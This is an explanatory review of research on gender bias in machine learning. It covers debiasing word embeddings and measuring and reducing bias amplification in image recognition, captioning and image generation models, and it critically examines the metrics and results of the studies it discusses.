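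In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that word frequency distorts the gender direction. When they doubled the sentences containing "boy" and retrained GloVe, the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed noticeably. They therefore removed a component related to frequency before applying the 2016 repair. Clustering accuracy for the 1,000 most gendered words was then 55.5%, compared with 62.1% for the 2016 repair alone and 50% for chance. However, they had tried each candidate component and kept the one that gave the lowest clustering accuracy, so a good score on that test was to be expected. The WEAT effect size for career and family, which they hadn't optimized, fell only from 1.81 to 1.53.

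Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding against a second program built to predict each word's gender score. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to be as superficial as the other methods but did not test it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* and got a clustering accuracy of 66%, compared with 88.9% for the 2016 repair on the same text. The text was one short book, *Metamorphosis*, with 1,312 different words, so the result is weak evidence about embeddings of normal size.

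Later methods protect against linear classifiers with much smaller edits. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection works about as well as the 35 rounds and changes the other words less. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest edit that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that this edit removes at most one direction when the concept has two values.

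Such an edit works by giving every group the same average vector. This removes the information a linear classifier would use, but the groups can still be easy to tell apart. For example, if half the female words lie at −1 on a line, half lie at 1, and the male words all lie at 0, both groups average 0, but the rule "near zero means male" still classifies every word correctly.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) measured how much this matters, using about 22,000 GloVe words labelled by their original gender score. The paper's method, LEOPARD, searches for a smaller set of dimensions in which female, male and neutral words have the same overall distribution, not just the same average. The table gives results for the version that applies LEACE first. The paper used a small neural network to try to recover whether a word had been female or male.

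| Vectors | Gender recovered | Match with human similarity ratings | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 300 dimensions | 100% | 0.70 | 100% |
| LEACE alone | 96.3% | 0.69 | 94% |
| LEOPARD, 200 dimensions left | 65.2% | 0.64 | 81% |
| LEOPARD, 125 dimensions left | 51.8% | 0.64 | 76% |
| LEOPARD, 25 dimensions left | 50.1% | 0.49 | 66% |

Guessing would recover gender 50% of the time. Chance would also preserve 50% of the neighbours, because "neighbours" here means the nearer half of all the words. LEOPARD therefore passes a strict version of the classifier test, but only after discarding more than half of the dimensions and about half of the neighbourhood structure beyond what chance would preserve. Saillenfest and Lemberger did not repeat the count of female and male neighbours.

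Erasing gender removed more useful information from vectors that BERT produced from online biographies. When LEOPARD reduced the recovery of gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the chance level of 53.5%, accuracy at predicting the person's occupation fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a better trade-off on the same biographies, but also explains that no method can erase gender and keep all of the information entangled with it. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore be unavoidable, because occupation is itself a clue to gender in the biographies.

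Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) also re-tested the original approach in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removing the main components of the gender pairs one at a time from GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings. Removing the first component cut direct bias to almost zero in all three. WEAT scores fell slowly and sometimes rose again, and each further removal distorted the embedding more.

### Whether to alter the embedding at all

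Bolukbasi and colleagues anticipated the objection that an embedding merely reflects society, so people should change society rather than the embedding. They replied that less biased software might help a little to change society, and that machine learning should at least not amplify bias. They accepted that an association between programmers and men could be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommended that developers "err on the side of neutrality".

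Gonen and Goldberg care more about what a system does with the vectors. Their worry is a program that reads CVs and learns to prefer men from words that are only indirectly male, which it could do without ever using "he" or "she". This suggests correcting and testing the decision, and several results support that approach:

- *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) found that classifiers of biographies acted less fairly with repaired embeddings. The suggested reason is that neutral words no longer add noise, so the words that are still gendered become a clearer signal. A stronger repair that also neutralised those words removed the signal.
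- In *Debiasing Word Embeddings with Nonlinear Geometry* (2022), repaired embeddings made little difference to bias in a classifier of toxic comments.
- *MDR Cluster-Debias* (2020) describes a method that beat earlier ones on Gonen and Goldberg's tests but improved coreference resolution much less. It warns of a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which researchers fix one measure of bias after another.

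Reducing gender bias in a classifier's decisions can make them less accurate. *Null It Out* also removed gender from the BERT vectors that a classifier used to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier identified their occupation correctly fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but overall accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Researchers who study society can use the stereotypes in embeddings as data. Garg and colleagues could trace a century of changing associations only because nobody had removed them, and Du and colleagues also consider embeddings a reasonable tool for studying stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where a researcher may need to know that a text concerns women. A historian can use the original embedding while a developer uses an altered copy, so these uses don't rule out a repair.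 But the developer can't assume that the copy is safe just because its gender direction has been removed, and has to test the finished system.

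## What did the study of visual role recognition find?

In the 2017 paper *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues found that an image model exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training photographs. Women made up about two thirds of the people cooking in those photographs but 84% in the model's predictions. This is called bias amplification, which occurs when a model's predictions link an activity or object to a gender more strongly than its training data did.

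Amplification is easier to measure in an image model than in a word embedding. Comparing an embedding with the text it was trained on requires a formula that converts word counts into distances between vectors. An image model produces the same kind of labels it learned from, so a researcher can count "woman cooking" in the training labels and in the model's predictions.

### Two collections of photographs

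The first collection was imSitu, the dataset for visual role recognition. Some of its 504 verbs, such as "wagging", mostly describe animals. Zhao and colleagues dropped these, which left 212 verbs and about 60,000 images.

Yatskar and colleagues had found the images by searching Google for phrases that contained each verb. Crowd workers then kept the images that showed the activity, on average about 7% of the results. Most verbs ended up with 200 to 400 images, whether the activity is common or rare in life. The share of women among imSitu's cooks therefore depends on which pictures people put online and which ones the search returned, so it isn't an estimate of who cooks.

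The second collection was MS-COCO, a standard set of photographs with labels for 80 types of object. It has no gender labels, so the researchers took gender from the captions. They labelled an image "man" or "woman" if any of its five captions contained that word. A photograph of a woman skiing is therefore not counted if all five captions call her a "skier". They discarded images whose captions mentioned both men and women. They also dropped objects that rarely appeared with people, which left 66 types of object and 25,000 images.

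### How the model chooses "man" or "woman"

For imSitu, the study used the model that came with the dataset, so nobody had designed it to demonstrate bias. This model, a conditional random field, multiplies the scores of the parts of a combination. A neural network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers, f. Each part, such as "woman as the agent of cooking", then gets the score

exp(w · f + b)

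Training sets w and b separately for each part. If two combinations differ only in the agent, everything else cancels:

p(woman cooking) / p(man cooking) = exp[(w₁ − w₂) · f + (b₁ − b₂)]

where w₁ and b₁ belong to "woman" and w₂ and b₂ to "man". The first term depends on the photograph, including the surroundings as well as the person. The second is the same for every photograph of cooking, so it can hold a general expectation that cooks are women.

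This expectation matters most when the person is hard to see. The model outputs only its most probable combination. If it assigns a two-thirds probability to "woman" in each of 30 unclear photographs, it will label all 30 "woman", although those probabilities imply that about ten show men. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, concluded that outputting only the most probable combination causes part, but not all, of the amplification.

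Newer models still show gender bias when images are unclear. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) found almost equal error rates for men and women when six recent models captioned COCO images. But *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) found that four models mostly answered "male", even for hairdressers, when forced to guess the gender of a person whose gender was hidden.

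For COCO, Zhao and colleagues trained a similar model themselves. It scores the gender and, separately, each pairing of that gender with an object in the image, so "snowboard" has different scores with "man" and "woman".

### Measuring the amplification

The bias score of a verb v towards men is

b(v, man) = count(v, man) / [count(v, man) + count(v, woman)]

A score of 0.5 means men and women appear equally often, and the score towards women is 1 minus the score towards men. For objects, the formula counts images that contain both the object and a man or a woman.

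The researchers calculate the score twice: b* from the training labels, and b̃ from the model's predictions on images it has not seen. They then take the gender g that had more than half of the training images for that verb and check whether its share grew:

mean amplification = (1 / number of verbs) × the sum of [b̃(v, g) − b*(v, g)] over all verbs

A positive difference means that the majority gender became more dominant. A negative one means that the predictions moved towards balance, or even past it. Here are three verbs that the paper mentions:

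| Verb | Majority in training | Share in training | Share in predictions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooking | women | 67% | 84% | 0.17 |
| serving | women | 60% | 88% | 0.28 |
| tuning | men | 88% | 100% | 0.12 |

These verbs are not typical, since the paper chose them as clear cases of amplification.

The calculation assumes that the new images contain roughly the same proportions of men and women as the training images, instead of using the new images' correct labels. This is reasonable because both sets come from the same collection. But a verb has only about 280 images on average, and about a fifth of these are in the development set, which researchers use to check a model before the final test. The true ratio for one verb can therefore differ between the two sets by several percentage points by chance. This makes the figure for any single verb uncertain, though chance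 differences should largely cancel out in an average over 212 verbs.

### What "33%" and "68%" mean for cooking

The study's best-known numbers are easy to misread. According to the abstract, cooking is "over 33% more likely to involve females than males" in the training set, and the model amplifies the disparity to 68%. Both numbers are gaps in percentage points:

| | Men | Women | Gap | Women for each man |
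|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 33% | 67% | 34 points | 2.0 |
| Predictions | 16% | 84% | 68 points | 5.3 |

The abstract's 33 was probably calculated from unrounded shares. Taken literally, "33% more likely" would mean four women for every three men, or 57% women, and "68% more likely" would mean 63% women, so the wording greatly understates both imbalances.

The gap also changes twice as fast as the bias score, because women gain every percentage point that men lose. For cooking, the gap rises from 34 to 68 points, which is an amplification of 0.17. The average verb's amplification of 0.050 would widen the gap by only 10 points.

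Several kinds of error could have produced the 16% figure. If a third of the cooks in the new images were men, and the model recognised cooking equally well for both genders, it must have labelled about half of those men as women. But it may also have failed to recognise cooking when a man was doing it, or labelled women as cooking when they were doing something else in a kitchen. This last error is quite plausible, since the model's top guess for the activity was wrong more often than right. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) later proposed a measure that separates errors about gender from errors about the activity.

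### Results for all verbs and objects

Zhao and colleagues report these results for the training data and the development set:

| | imSitu verbs | COCO objects |
|---|---|---|
| Lean male in training | 64.6% | 86.6% |
| Average share of men in those | 71% | 65% |
| Strong initial skew (bias score of at least 0.7) | 46.95% | 37.9% |
| Showed amplification | 45.75% | 65.67% |
| Mean amplification | 0.050 | 0.036 |
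| Mean amplification with a strong initial skew | 0.072 | 0.081 |

The verbs that leaned female included "shopping", "microwaving" and "washing", and those that leaned male included "driving", "shooting" and "coaching". Many of these match familiar stereotypes, though the study did not test this. The paper describes the average male-leaning verb as "roughly 3:1 male", but 71% is about 2.4 to 1.

Among the COCO objects, snowboards, tennis rackets and boats leaned towards men, and knives, forks and spoons towards women. The model amplified the skew of all three utensils. It also raised the male share for "keyboard" and "mouse" by more than 0.1 each. The figure of 86.6% is weaker evidence about particular objects than it seems. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, according to Wang and Russakovsky, so even an object with no connection to either gender would lean male.

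Strongly skewed verbs and objects were amplified more, although their skew had less room to increase. A verb paired with men 88% of the time can rise by only 12 percentage points. The figures in the table imply a mean amplification of about 0.03 for the remaining verbs and less than 0.01 for the remaining objects. Nearly all the amplification in COCO therefore came from objects that were already strongly associated with one gender.

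Only 97 of the 212 verbs (45.75%) showed any amplification, and in the rest it was absent or reversed. For the mean across all verbs to reach 0.050, amplification in those 97 must have averaged at least 0.11, which is a large effect.

The 45.75% figure is uncertain, however. Slides from a talk on the study give 69% of verbs, with the same mean. Jia and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2020 and also found that most activities became more skewed in the direction they already leaned. The lower figure may be an error or rest on a stricter definition that the paper doesn't state. Either way, the mean combines rises and falls that partly cancel out. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang later developed this objection in *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022).

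### Holding predictions near the training ratio

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy called RBA, for "reducing bias amplification". It leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts the labels the model gives to a whole batch of images. For every verb, the share of men in the predictions should stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. For cooking, the allowed range is 28% to 38%.

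A single image has no gender ratio, so the program has to consider all the test images together. Checking every possible combination of labels would take far too long. Lagrangian relaxation avoids this by turning each limit into a penalty that grows for as long as the predictions break the limit. The lower limit for cooking is

men / (men + women) ≥ 0.28

which is the same as

0.28 × women − 0.72 × men ≤ 0

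Suppose that a batch contains 100 people whom the model labels as cooking. The program then works as follows:

1. It gives every image its highest-scoring combination of labels. This produces 84 women and 16 men, and 0.28 × 84 − 0.72 × 16 = 12. The result is above 0, so the predictions break the limit.
2. It multiplies the 12 by a step size of 0.1 and adds the result to the penalty, λ, which started at 0. Now λ is 1.2.
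3. It lowers the score of "woman cooking" by 0.28 × λ, or about 0.34, in every image, and raises the score of "man cooking" by 0.72 × λ, or about 0.86. (These scores are logarithms, so the program adds and subtracts instead of multiplying.) "Man" has gained 1.2 on "woman".
4. It labels all the images again with the new scores. If "woman" was ahead of "man" by less than 1.2, "man" now ranks higher.
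5. It repeats the process until every verb is within its limits, or for 100 rounds.

The labels of the least certain images change first, which makes sense because a general expectation about cooks is most likely to have decided those labels. But the adjustment applies to the combination of gender and activity, so it can change the activity too. For example, it could change a photograph's label from a man washing to a man cooking, which would also bring the ratio closer to its target.

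A developer can apply RBA without retraining the model, and it works with any model that scores combinations of labels. The main practical drawback, noted in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), is that the program must run RBA's computationally intensive calculation on all the test images before it can label any of them. That would suit someone cataloguing an archive, but not an app that has to label each photograph as it arrives.

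### How much the remedy changed

The remedy reduced amplification by 40.5% for verbs and 47.5% for objects on the test sets:

| | Outside the limits | Mean amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs, development set | 154 → 107 | 0.050 → 0.024 | 24.07% → 23.97% |
| Verbs, test set | 149 → 102 | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14% → 24.01% |
| Objects, development set | 40 → 24 | 0.032 → 0.022 | 45.27% → 45.19% |
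| Objects, test set | 38 → 16 | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40% → 45.38% |

(For objects in the development set, the paper gives the original amplification as 0.036 in its text and 0.032 in its table of results.)

The remedy hardly changed accuracy. Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength, and for a developer it is one. But accuracy for the verbs fell slightly, when it should have risen slightly if most of the changed labels had been corrections, such as a man's label changing from "woman" to "man". This suggests that the remedy improved the totals without reliably improving the labels of individual people. The evidence is weak, because the accuracy score covers all the roles in an image, including tools and places, so a few changes to the agent would barely affect it.

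Many ratios also remained outside their limits, including those of 102 of the 212 verbs on the test set. For cooking, the study's main example, the share of men rose only from 16% to 20%, short of the 28% that the limit required. The remedy therefore removed only about a quarter of the amplification for that verb.

Zhao and colleagues don't explain why cooking stopped at 20%. They found that the remedy had most difficulty with verbs whose initial skew was small, and suggest that the bias is partly in the images. The penalty shifts the scores by the same amount in every photograph, so it can't correct a model that has learned to treat a stove or an apron as evidence of a woman. This may partly explain the result for cooking, but it can't fully explain it, because under the rule as the paper states it, the penalty keeps growing while the ratio is outside the limits. After 100 rounds, it should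 have been large enough to change almost any label.

The target is the training ratio rather than equal numbers of men and women, so a perfect result for cooking would still be two women for every man. The slides describe the goal as predictions that are "not more biased than the data". *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, likewise says that reducing amplification in general removes only the bias that the model adds.

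The remedy can make predictions less balanced, because the limits apply in both directions. If men made up 80% of a verb's training examples and 70% of its predictions, the program would raise their predicted share to at least 75%.

A developer could set the target to 50% instead, since the method accepts any ratio. But if 67 of 100 cooks in a batch really are women, the program would then have to label at least 17 of the women as men. Matching the training ratio avoids these forced errors as long as the new photographs have a similar mix of male and female cooks. If they come from restaurant kitchens staffed mostly by men, for example, holding the predictions at one third men would also cause mistakes.

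## Do models strengthen the stereotypes in their data?

Many models strengthen the gender associations in their data, but some weaken them, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it. One cause of strengthening is that models tend to label unclear photographs with the gender that is more common for the activity, which is also the guess that produces the fewest mistakes.

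### The most accurate guess

Take 100 photographs of people cooking, 67 of women and 33 of men. Suppose that gender is clear in 49 of them and unclear in the other 51, perhaps because the cook has turned away. A model that tries to make as few mistakes as possible will label them like this:

| Photographs | Women | Men | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 33 | 16 | 33 | 16 |
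| Unclear | 34 | 17 | 51 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 33 | 84 | 16 |

The model gets 83 labels right. It could match the real totals by labelling a random third of the 51 unclear photographs "man", but then it would get only about 28 of the 51 right instead of 34. In this example, reducing the amplification means about six fewer correct labels.

The result matches the 84% that Zhao and colleagues found for cooking because the example uses 51 unclear photographs. Their model also made other kinds of mistakes, so the match doesn't show that half of the real photographs were unclear.

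In practice, clarity is a matter of degree. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what the most accurate possible classifier does when the evidence for each of two classes follows a bell curve. Let p be the real share of the larger class, and D the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The classifier assigns this share of cases to the larger class:

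1 − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2), with β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the larger class makes up two thirds of the cases, the formula gives:

| Distance D | Predicted share of the larger class |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 1 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 92% |

When the evidence is good, the predictions are split in nearly the same ratio as the data. As the evidence gets weaker, the classifier relies more on the 2:1 odds. If the classes are equally common, there is no amplification at any distance. A stronger skew in the data can outweigh clearer evidence, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found more amplification for verbs that were already strongly skewed.

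Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable because any correction would make the classifier less accurate. That is true only if the model has to guess one of the two labels, and not if it can output "person" or a probability.

They also found a kind of bias amplification that can be avoided. With too little training data, gradient descent, the usual training method, gives weak clues too much weight. If more of the weak clues point to one class, the model predicts that class too often, even when the two classes are equally common. Removing such clues from a network that judged whether faces were "attractive" eliminated 95% of the excess predictions.

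### Problems with the 2017 measure

The 2017 measure checks whether the majority gender for an activity or object makes up a larger share of the predictions than of the training images. Wang and Russakovsky raised three objections to it and re-examined the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released.

The first objection is that the measure ignores base rates. Men appear in about 71% of these COCO images but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women relative to the base rate. The measure still classifies ovens as male because 56% is more than half. The model lowered the male share for ovens by another 10 percentage points, which strengthened the association with women, but the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

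The measure also ignores negative associations, such as the one between men and cooking. Suppose that 40 of the 50 women and 10 of the 50 men in a test are cooking. One model misses all ten men who are cooking. Another recognises everyone who is cooking but also labels the ten remaining women as cooking. Each model makes ten mistakes that fit the stereotype, yet the first scores 0.20 and the second only 0.03.

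Finally, the measure can't distinguish a model that guesses gender from an activity or object from one that guesses the activity or object from gender. Men's share of keyboard images rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The problem was that the model guessed gender from keyboards, labelling 78% of the people with keyboards as men. It didn't predict too many keyboards in images of men, since it reported them in 0.20% of those images and 0.32% contained one.

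Wang and Russakovsky therefore calculate two differences for each pair of a gender and an object:

- Gender to object: P(predicted object | real gender) − P(real object | real gender)
- Object to gender: P(predicted gender | real object) − P(real gender | real object)

The formula reverses the sign for any pair that is less common in the data than expected by chance. It then averages over all pairs, separately for each direction.

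They tested the new measure by training models on images in which they had masked the people:

| | Original images | Noisy mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gender to object | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Object to gender | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

This is good evidence for the majority-guess explanation. Hiding people made more of the images unclear, and the models then relied more on objects to guess gender. The results for the two masks overlap within random variation, so the main contrast is between the masked and original images.

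Wang and Russakovsky's most damaging result for the COCO figures came from a much simpler change, adjusting the cut-off for "man" so that the model predicted it about as often as men appeared. The original model had labelled 75.6% of the images "man", when men appeared in 71.2%. The adjustment reduced mean amplification, on the 2017 measure, from 0.040 to 0.001. RBA, the remedy in the original study, had only reduced it to 0.021.

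Most of the average amplification in COCO therefore seems to come from a general preference for "man", not from separate exaggerations for each object. Individual objects may still show amplification, because the average of 0.001 relies on the same measure that gets the direction wrong for ovens. The re-analysis didn't cover the imSitu activities, so the figures for cooking are unchanged.

Bias amplification can also vary a lot between training runs of the same model, even when accuracy hardly changes, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting a margin of error. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave none.

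### A controlled study

Researchers can't control how visible a person's gender is in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to learn from them when amplification occurs. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups instead. They inverted some images, then trained models to sort all the images into two classes. Inversion represented gender, and the class represented the activity. The researchers could choose how closely the two were associated, for example by inverting 20% of one class and 80% of the other.

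The models showed no amplification when inversion and class were unrelated. When the two were related but not perfectly matched, the models consistently amplified the association, usually more when it was stronger.

The amplification was greatest early in training. The models quickly learned to classify images that fitted the pattern but took much longer to get the exceptions right. Hall and colleagues suspected this was because inversion is easier to recognise than the class. They tested this by swapping the two, so that the models had to predict inversion and the class became the group. The models then weakened the association early in training.

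Another experiment overlaid two pictures, one showing the group and one showing the class, and varied which was easier to see. The models weakened the association when the group picture was faint and amplified it when the group picture dominated. This suggests that models amplify an association when the group is easier to recognise than the class they have to predict. By the same reasoning, a model may guess "cooking" from a woman's presence if she is easier to recognise than the activity.

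Very small and very large models amplified the association more than medium-sized ones. The value of weight decay, a training parameter, that gave the best accuracy was about a third of the value that minimised amplification. These experiments involved only two classes and artificial groups, so the exact settings may not carry over to photographs of people. The general pattern has some theoretical support. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse how standard training can favour the majority's features and neglect the minority's, and calculate a minimum for the additional training needed.

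### Balancing the data

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce amplification by removing the imbalance in the data. They trained on equal numbers of women and men for each activity, but this made almost no difference to their measure of amplification.

Their models predicted objects or activities but not gender, so the researchers couldn't count gender labels. They measured leakage, which is how well a second program could work out a person's gender from the labels. They trained one such program on the correct labels and another on the model's outputs. Because the model makes mistakes, they also added random errors to the correct labels until these were only as accurate as the model. Amplification is the leakage from the model's outputs minus the leakage from these noisy labels.

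| Dataset | Correct labels | Model outputs | Noisy labels | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 |

Guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time. After balancing, the models' outputs still revealed a good deal about gender, even though the correct labels revealed little.

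Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled features of the images. For example, children might often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men. A model that uses children as a clue to cooking will predict "cooking" more often for women, even if half the cooks in the data are men. Balancing every such feature is impossible because most have no labels.

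The size of these figures is somewhat uncertain. The second program received the model's predictions as detailed numerical scores but the correct labels only as yes or no. Scores carry more information, so some of the difference may come from the format rather than a stronger association. Balancing also cut the COCO training data from 22,826 images to 6,156, which made the model less accurate. Neither point undermines the main result that gender remained easy to recover.

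Measures that count how often labels occur together would not detect this. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a balanced set of cooking images in which the people wearing hairnets are mostly women. A model could learn to connect hairnets, women and cooking, but both the 2017 measure and Wang and Russakovsky's replacement would report no amplification, because both are based on the assumption that balanced labels leave nothing to amplify. Their proposed measure, DPA, uses prediction instead of counting and still separates the two directions.

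Wang and colleagues got better results by training the model against a program that tried to detect gender in the model's internal representation of the image. This reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. RBA, which adjusts only the totals, didn't help by this measure. Amplification went from 12.9 to 13.2 when it was applied to a COCO model that also predicted gender.

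### Captions that mention gender

A captioning model can avoid guessing gender by using a word such as "person". *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found that a standard model often guessed anyway, and that most of its mistakes were on images of women. The model was trained on COCO, where men greatly outnumber women.

| Model | Women: right / wrong / neutral | Men: right / wrong / neutral |
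|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46% / 34% / 20% | 75% / 4% / 21% |
| Trained on equal numbers | 48% / 34% / 19% | 76% / 4% / 20% |
| Equalizer | 57% / 13% / 30% | 59% / 5% / 36% |

Balancing the numbers of women and men barely helped here either. Burns and colleagues suggest that particular objects, such as umbrellas, still appeared more often with one gender.

The captioning model Equalizer adds two goals to normal training. When the person in a photograph is masked, "man" and "woman" should be equally probable. When the person is visible, the model should strongly prefer the correct word to the other. Neither goal penalises "person", so the model can remain neutral. Equalizer mislabelled far fewer women as men, but it also used the correct word for men less often, mostly because it wrote neutral captions instead.

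The standard model also exaggerated the links between gender and objects. In captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person, human writers used a male word 40% of the time, the standard model 81% and Equalizer 65%. For female words in captions that mentioned an umbrella and a person, the figures were 40%, 64% and 56%. Some of this increase may come from using gendered words where people wrote neutral ones, rather than from getting anyone's gender wrong. The human captions aren't a perfect standard, since Burns and colleagues observed that people sometimes wrote "man" for a snowboarder whose gender wasn't visible.

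To see what the models relied on, the researchers mapped which part of each image most influenced the gendered word. For "man", the most influential point fell on the person in 34% of cases with the standard model and 45% with the improved model, Equalizer. A random point would fall on the person in 20% of cases. Even Equalizer often relied more on the surroundings than on the person.

Equalizer can also introduce stereotypes elsewhere in a caption. Wang and Russakovsky show examples where it corrected "man" to "woman" but added an object that wasn't there, such as a glass of wine. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

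Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, tested this more systematically with a directional measure for whole captions. It uses the same idea as leakage. To measure the effect of gender on objects, for instance, the researchers remove the gendered words from a caption and train a program to guess the gender from the rest. They do this for human and machine captions, adjust for how common each object and gender is, and calculate

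(machine bias − human bias) / (machine bias + human bias)

A positive score means that the machine captions are more biased. All 13 captioning models had negative scores for the effect of gender on objects, but eight had positive scores for the effect of objects on gender. Three of the models weren't trained on COCO, so their scores don't measure amplification. All three had negative scores in both directions, which means that eight of the ten models trained on COCO strengthened the association from objects to gender.

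Adding Equalizer to a captioning model reduced its score for objects to gender only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.26. Its score for gender to objects rose from −0.44 to −0.09, so its captions were still less biased than the human captions, but by a much smaller margin. The negative scores may not be entirely due to gender, because the adjustment gives a lower score to a model that mentions fewer objects. Still, the comparison shows that a remedy can improve the score in one direction and worsen it in the other.

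### Image generators and their captions

Researchers can't check an image generator's output against a correct answer. If someone asks for "a photo of an engineer", a picture of a woman and a picture of a man are equally valid, so researchers can only compare the proportions of women and men over many images.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training images. Averaged across occupations, the gender split in the generated images was 12.6 percentage points further from 50:50 than in the training images, which looks like considerable amplification. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones.

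But unlike the requests, many training captions state the person's gender, and they do so more often when it is unexpected. Captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. This is the same reporting bias that makes "male nurse" a common phrase. Among training images of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the images the model generated.

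| Training images used for comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions most similar to the request | 6.8 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.4 |

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent amplification comes from comparing unlike texts. By their account, the model doesn't add most of the extra bias, but a user who asks for a picture of an engineer without specifying a gender still gets a man nine times out of ten.

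### How guidance changes the proportions

Some amplification arises only when the generator is running. Most image generators start with random noise and remove it in small steps. At each step, the program compares what it would do with and without the user's request, then exaggerates the difference. This is called guidance, and a number called the guidance scale controls its strength.

A simplified calculation shows how guidance can affect gender. Suppose that all images of women fit the request equally well, and so do all images of men. If the guidance scale is w, then

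odds of a woman = (odds with the request)^w / (odds without a request)^(w − 1)

If the model produces two women for every man with the request alone, and equal numbers without a request, a scale of 3 raises the ratio to 8:1. The share of women goes from 67% to 89%, although the model hasn't changed.

The formula also shows that guidance exaggerates the difference from the model's images without a request, which needn't be balanced. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, found evidence of this in two generators. They compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations and four wordings of the request:

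| Generator | Male-majority occupations that became more male | Female-majority occupations that became more female |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| FLUX.2 | 96.2% | 39.6% |

"Majority" here refers to the US workforce. The difference probably arises because both models leaned towards women when given no request. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance tended to raise the share of women only if that share was already above about 63%. Below that, guidance pushed the images towards men. When the researchers shifted the no-request baseline towards men, this threshold moved to 50%.

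This is unusually direct evidence of amplification, because the model and the requests stay the same and only one setting changes. But the bias also has other sources. Kim and colleagues developed a correction that reduced how much the share of women in FLUX.2's images varied with guidance, from 15.9 to 8.4 percentage points. At the guidance setting that gave the least equal split for each occupation, the images were still an average of 36 points away from equal, down from 44.

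### Training data, the workforce or equal shares

A model can amplify bias by one standard and reduce it by another. Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They measured how strongly an occupation influenced its choice of pronoun and compared the same outputs with three baselines:

| Baseline | Amplification, occupation to pronoun |
|---|---|
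| Equal use of "he" and "she" | 0.137 |
| Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US workforce | −0.125 |

The model is more biased than an equal split, slightly more biased than Wikipedia and less biased than the workforce. Only the comparison with Wikipedia measures amplification in the usual sense, and Wikipedia is just part of the training data. Being less biased than the workforce doesn't make the model harmless, because it also preferred "he" overall.

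In 2025, the same problem affected an audit of 13 commercial image generators. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, compared their images with labour statistics, not with their training data. Each generator received 25 requests for stereotypically male professions, 25 for stereotypically female ones and 25 for others. Contreras then calculated how much further from 50% the images were than the workforce:

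[(share of men in images − 0.5) / (share of men in the workforce − 0.5) − 1] × 100

and averaged the results for male and female professions. Compared with US labour data, the scores ranged from 43.81% more skew for Runway's Gen-4 to 58.51% less for Amazon's Nova Canvas.

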